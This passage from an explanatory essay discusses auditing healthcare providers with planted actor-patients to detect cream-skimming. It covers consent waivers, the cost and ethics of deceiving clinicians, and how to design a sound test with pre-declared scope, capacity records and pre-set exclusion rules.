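Providers who know that some patients are planted, but can't tell which, may start accepting real hard cases too. That would be good for patients, though it would hide the providers' earlier behavior from the auditor.

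### Deceiving busy people

Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020) explain in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales* that researchers resort to deception because records leave things out, people misreport what they do, and an observer's presence can change their behaviour. But planted patients take up time that real ones need. Twenty half-hour appointments would fill ten hours of a doctor's schedule. *Secret shopper studies*, a guide to the method, advises researchers to keep their phone scripts short and not to book real appointments.

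Training the actors is expensive. For *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, researchers in Pakistan trained 32 recruits over two months and selected 23 of them. Making one or two calls to each of several hundred practices, as in Toronto, is cheaper, but so few calls to each can't show whether any particular practice is cream-skimming.

Ethics boards have often let researchers send in actors without the providers' consent. Two committees waived consent for *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* because asking for it would have threatened the study's validity and made the actors easier to detect, and because the risk to everyone involved was minimal. The mystery-shopper study that limited actors to a temperature check and a look at the throat relied on three conditions from an ethical analysis by Rhodes and Miller: confidentiality,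 minimal risk to the research subjects, and potentially valuable results. Its researchers destroyed the sheet that linked their data to the clinics' addresses.

Others have warned providers without revealing the details. Researchers wrote to every pharmacy selected for *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies* that visits would take place "in 2020". Researchers in Nepal got providers' consent by telephone for *Evaluation of Academic Detailing Programme on Childhood Diarrhoea Management* and told them to expect three simulated visits.

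Most doctors may not mind unannounced visits from actors posing as patients. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) asked 64 providers in New Jersey to take part in a study that used such visits, and 59 volunteered (*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*). A cream-skimmer might be among the few who decline. *Simulation-based education* also warns that clinicians may feel betrayed when they learn that a patient was an actor, even if they consented months earlier.

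The usual ethical justification doesn't easily cover accusing anyone. Researchers who have destroyed the list of clinics can report how common refusals are, but not which clinics refused. If a doctor could lose a contract or a licence because of the result, the risk is no longer minimal. An auditor who wants to act against one provider therefore needs legal authority, or the provider's agreement in advance that the results may have consequences.

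### What a sound test needs

Independent experts should rate the difficulty of the cases before anyone presents them. In the Dutch study, a separate panel of GPs agreed that self-care advice was reasonable for four of the seven cases and that callers with the other three should be seen the same evening. Including both kinds also lets auditors detect a service that sends everyone to a doctor, which was not possible with the New Zealand scripts. To test for cream-skimming, the panel should also estimate how many of the cases an honest provider with the same staff and equipment would decline. If the experts' estimates run from 15% to 40%, the auditor should calculate the likelihood ratio across that range.

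The provider should declare its scope before the test, including the conditions it treats, how severe they can be and which cases it refers elsewhere. A clinic that has listed kidney failure can't easily say later that a patient with it is out of scope. A clinic could protect itself by declaring a very narrow scope, but the auditor can compare the declaration with the patients the clinic treated in earlier years.

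Someone also has to record the clinic's free beds, staff on duty and next open appointment on the day of each planted case, because a claim to have been full is almost impossible to check six months later. If the auditor can't get these records, sending an easy planted case on the same day is a partial substitute. But a clinic that accepts the easy case may still have lacked the longer appointment or intensive care bed that the hard patient needed.

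The auditor should also decide in advance how many cases to use, whether a place on a waiting list counts as a refusal, and when to exclude a case because the provider recognised the actor. Exclusions made after seeing the results can exaggerate the evidence. If the auditor sees nine refusals in twenty cases and then discards three of the acceptances, assuming the clinic recognised those actors, the likelihood ratio rises from 66 to about 630.
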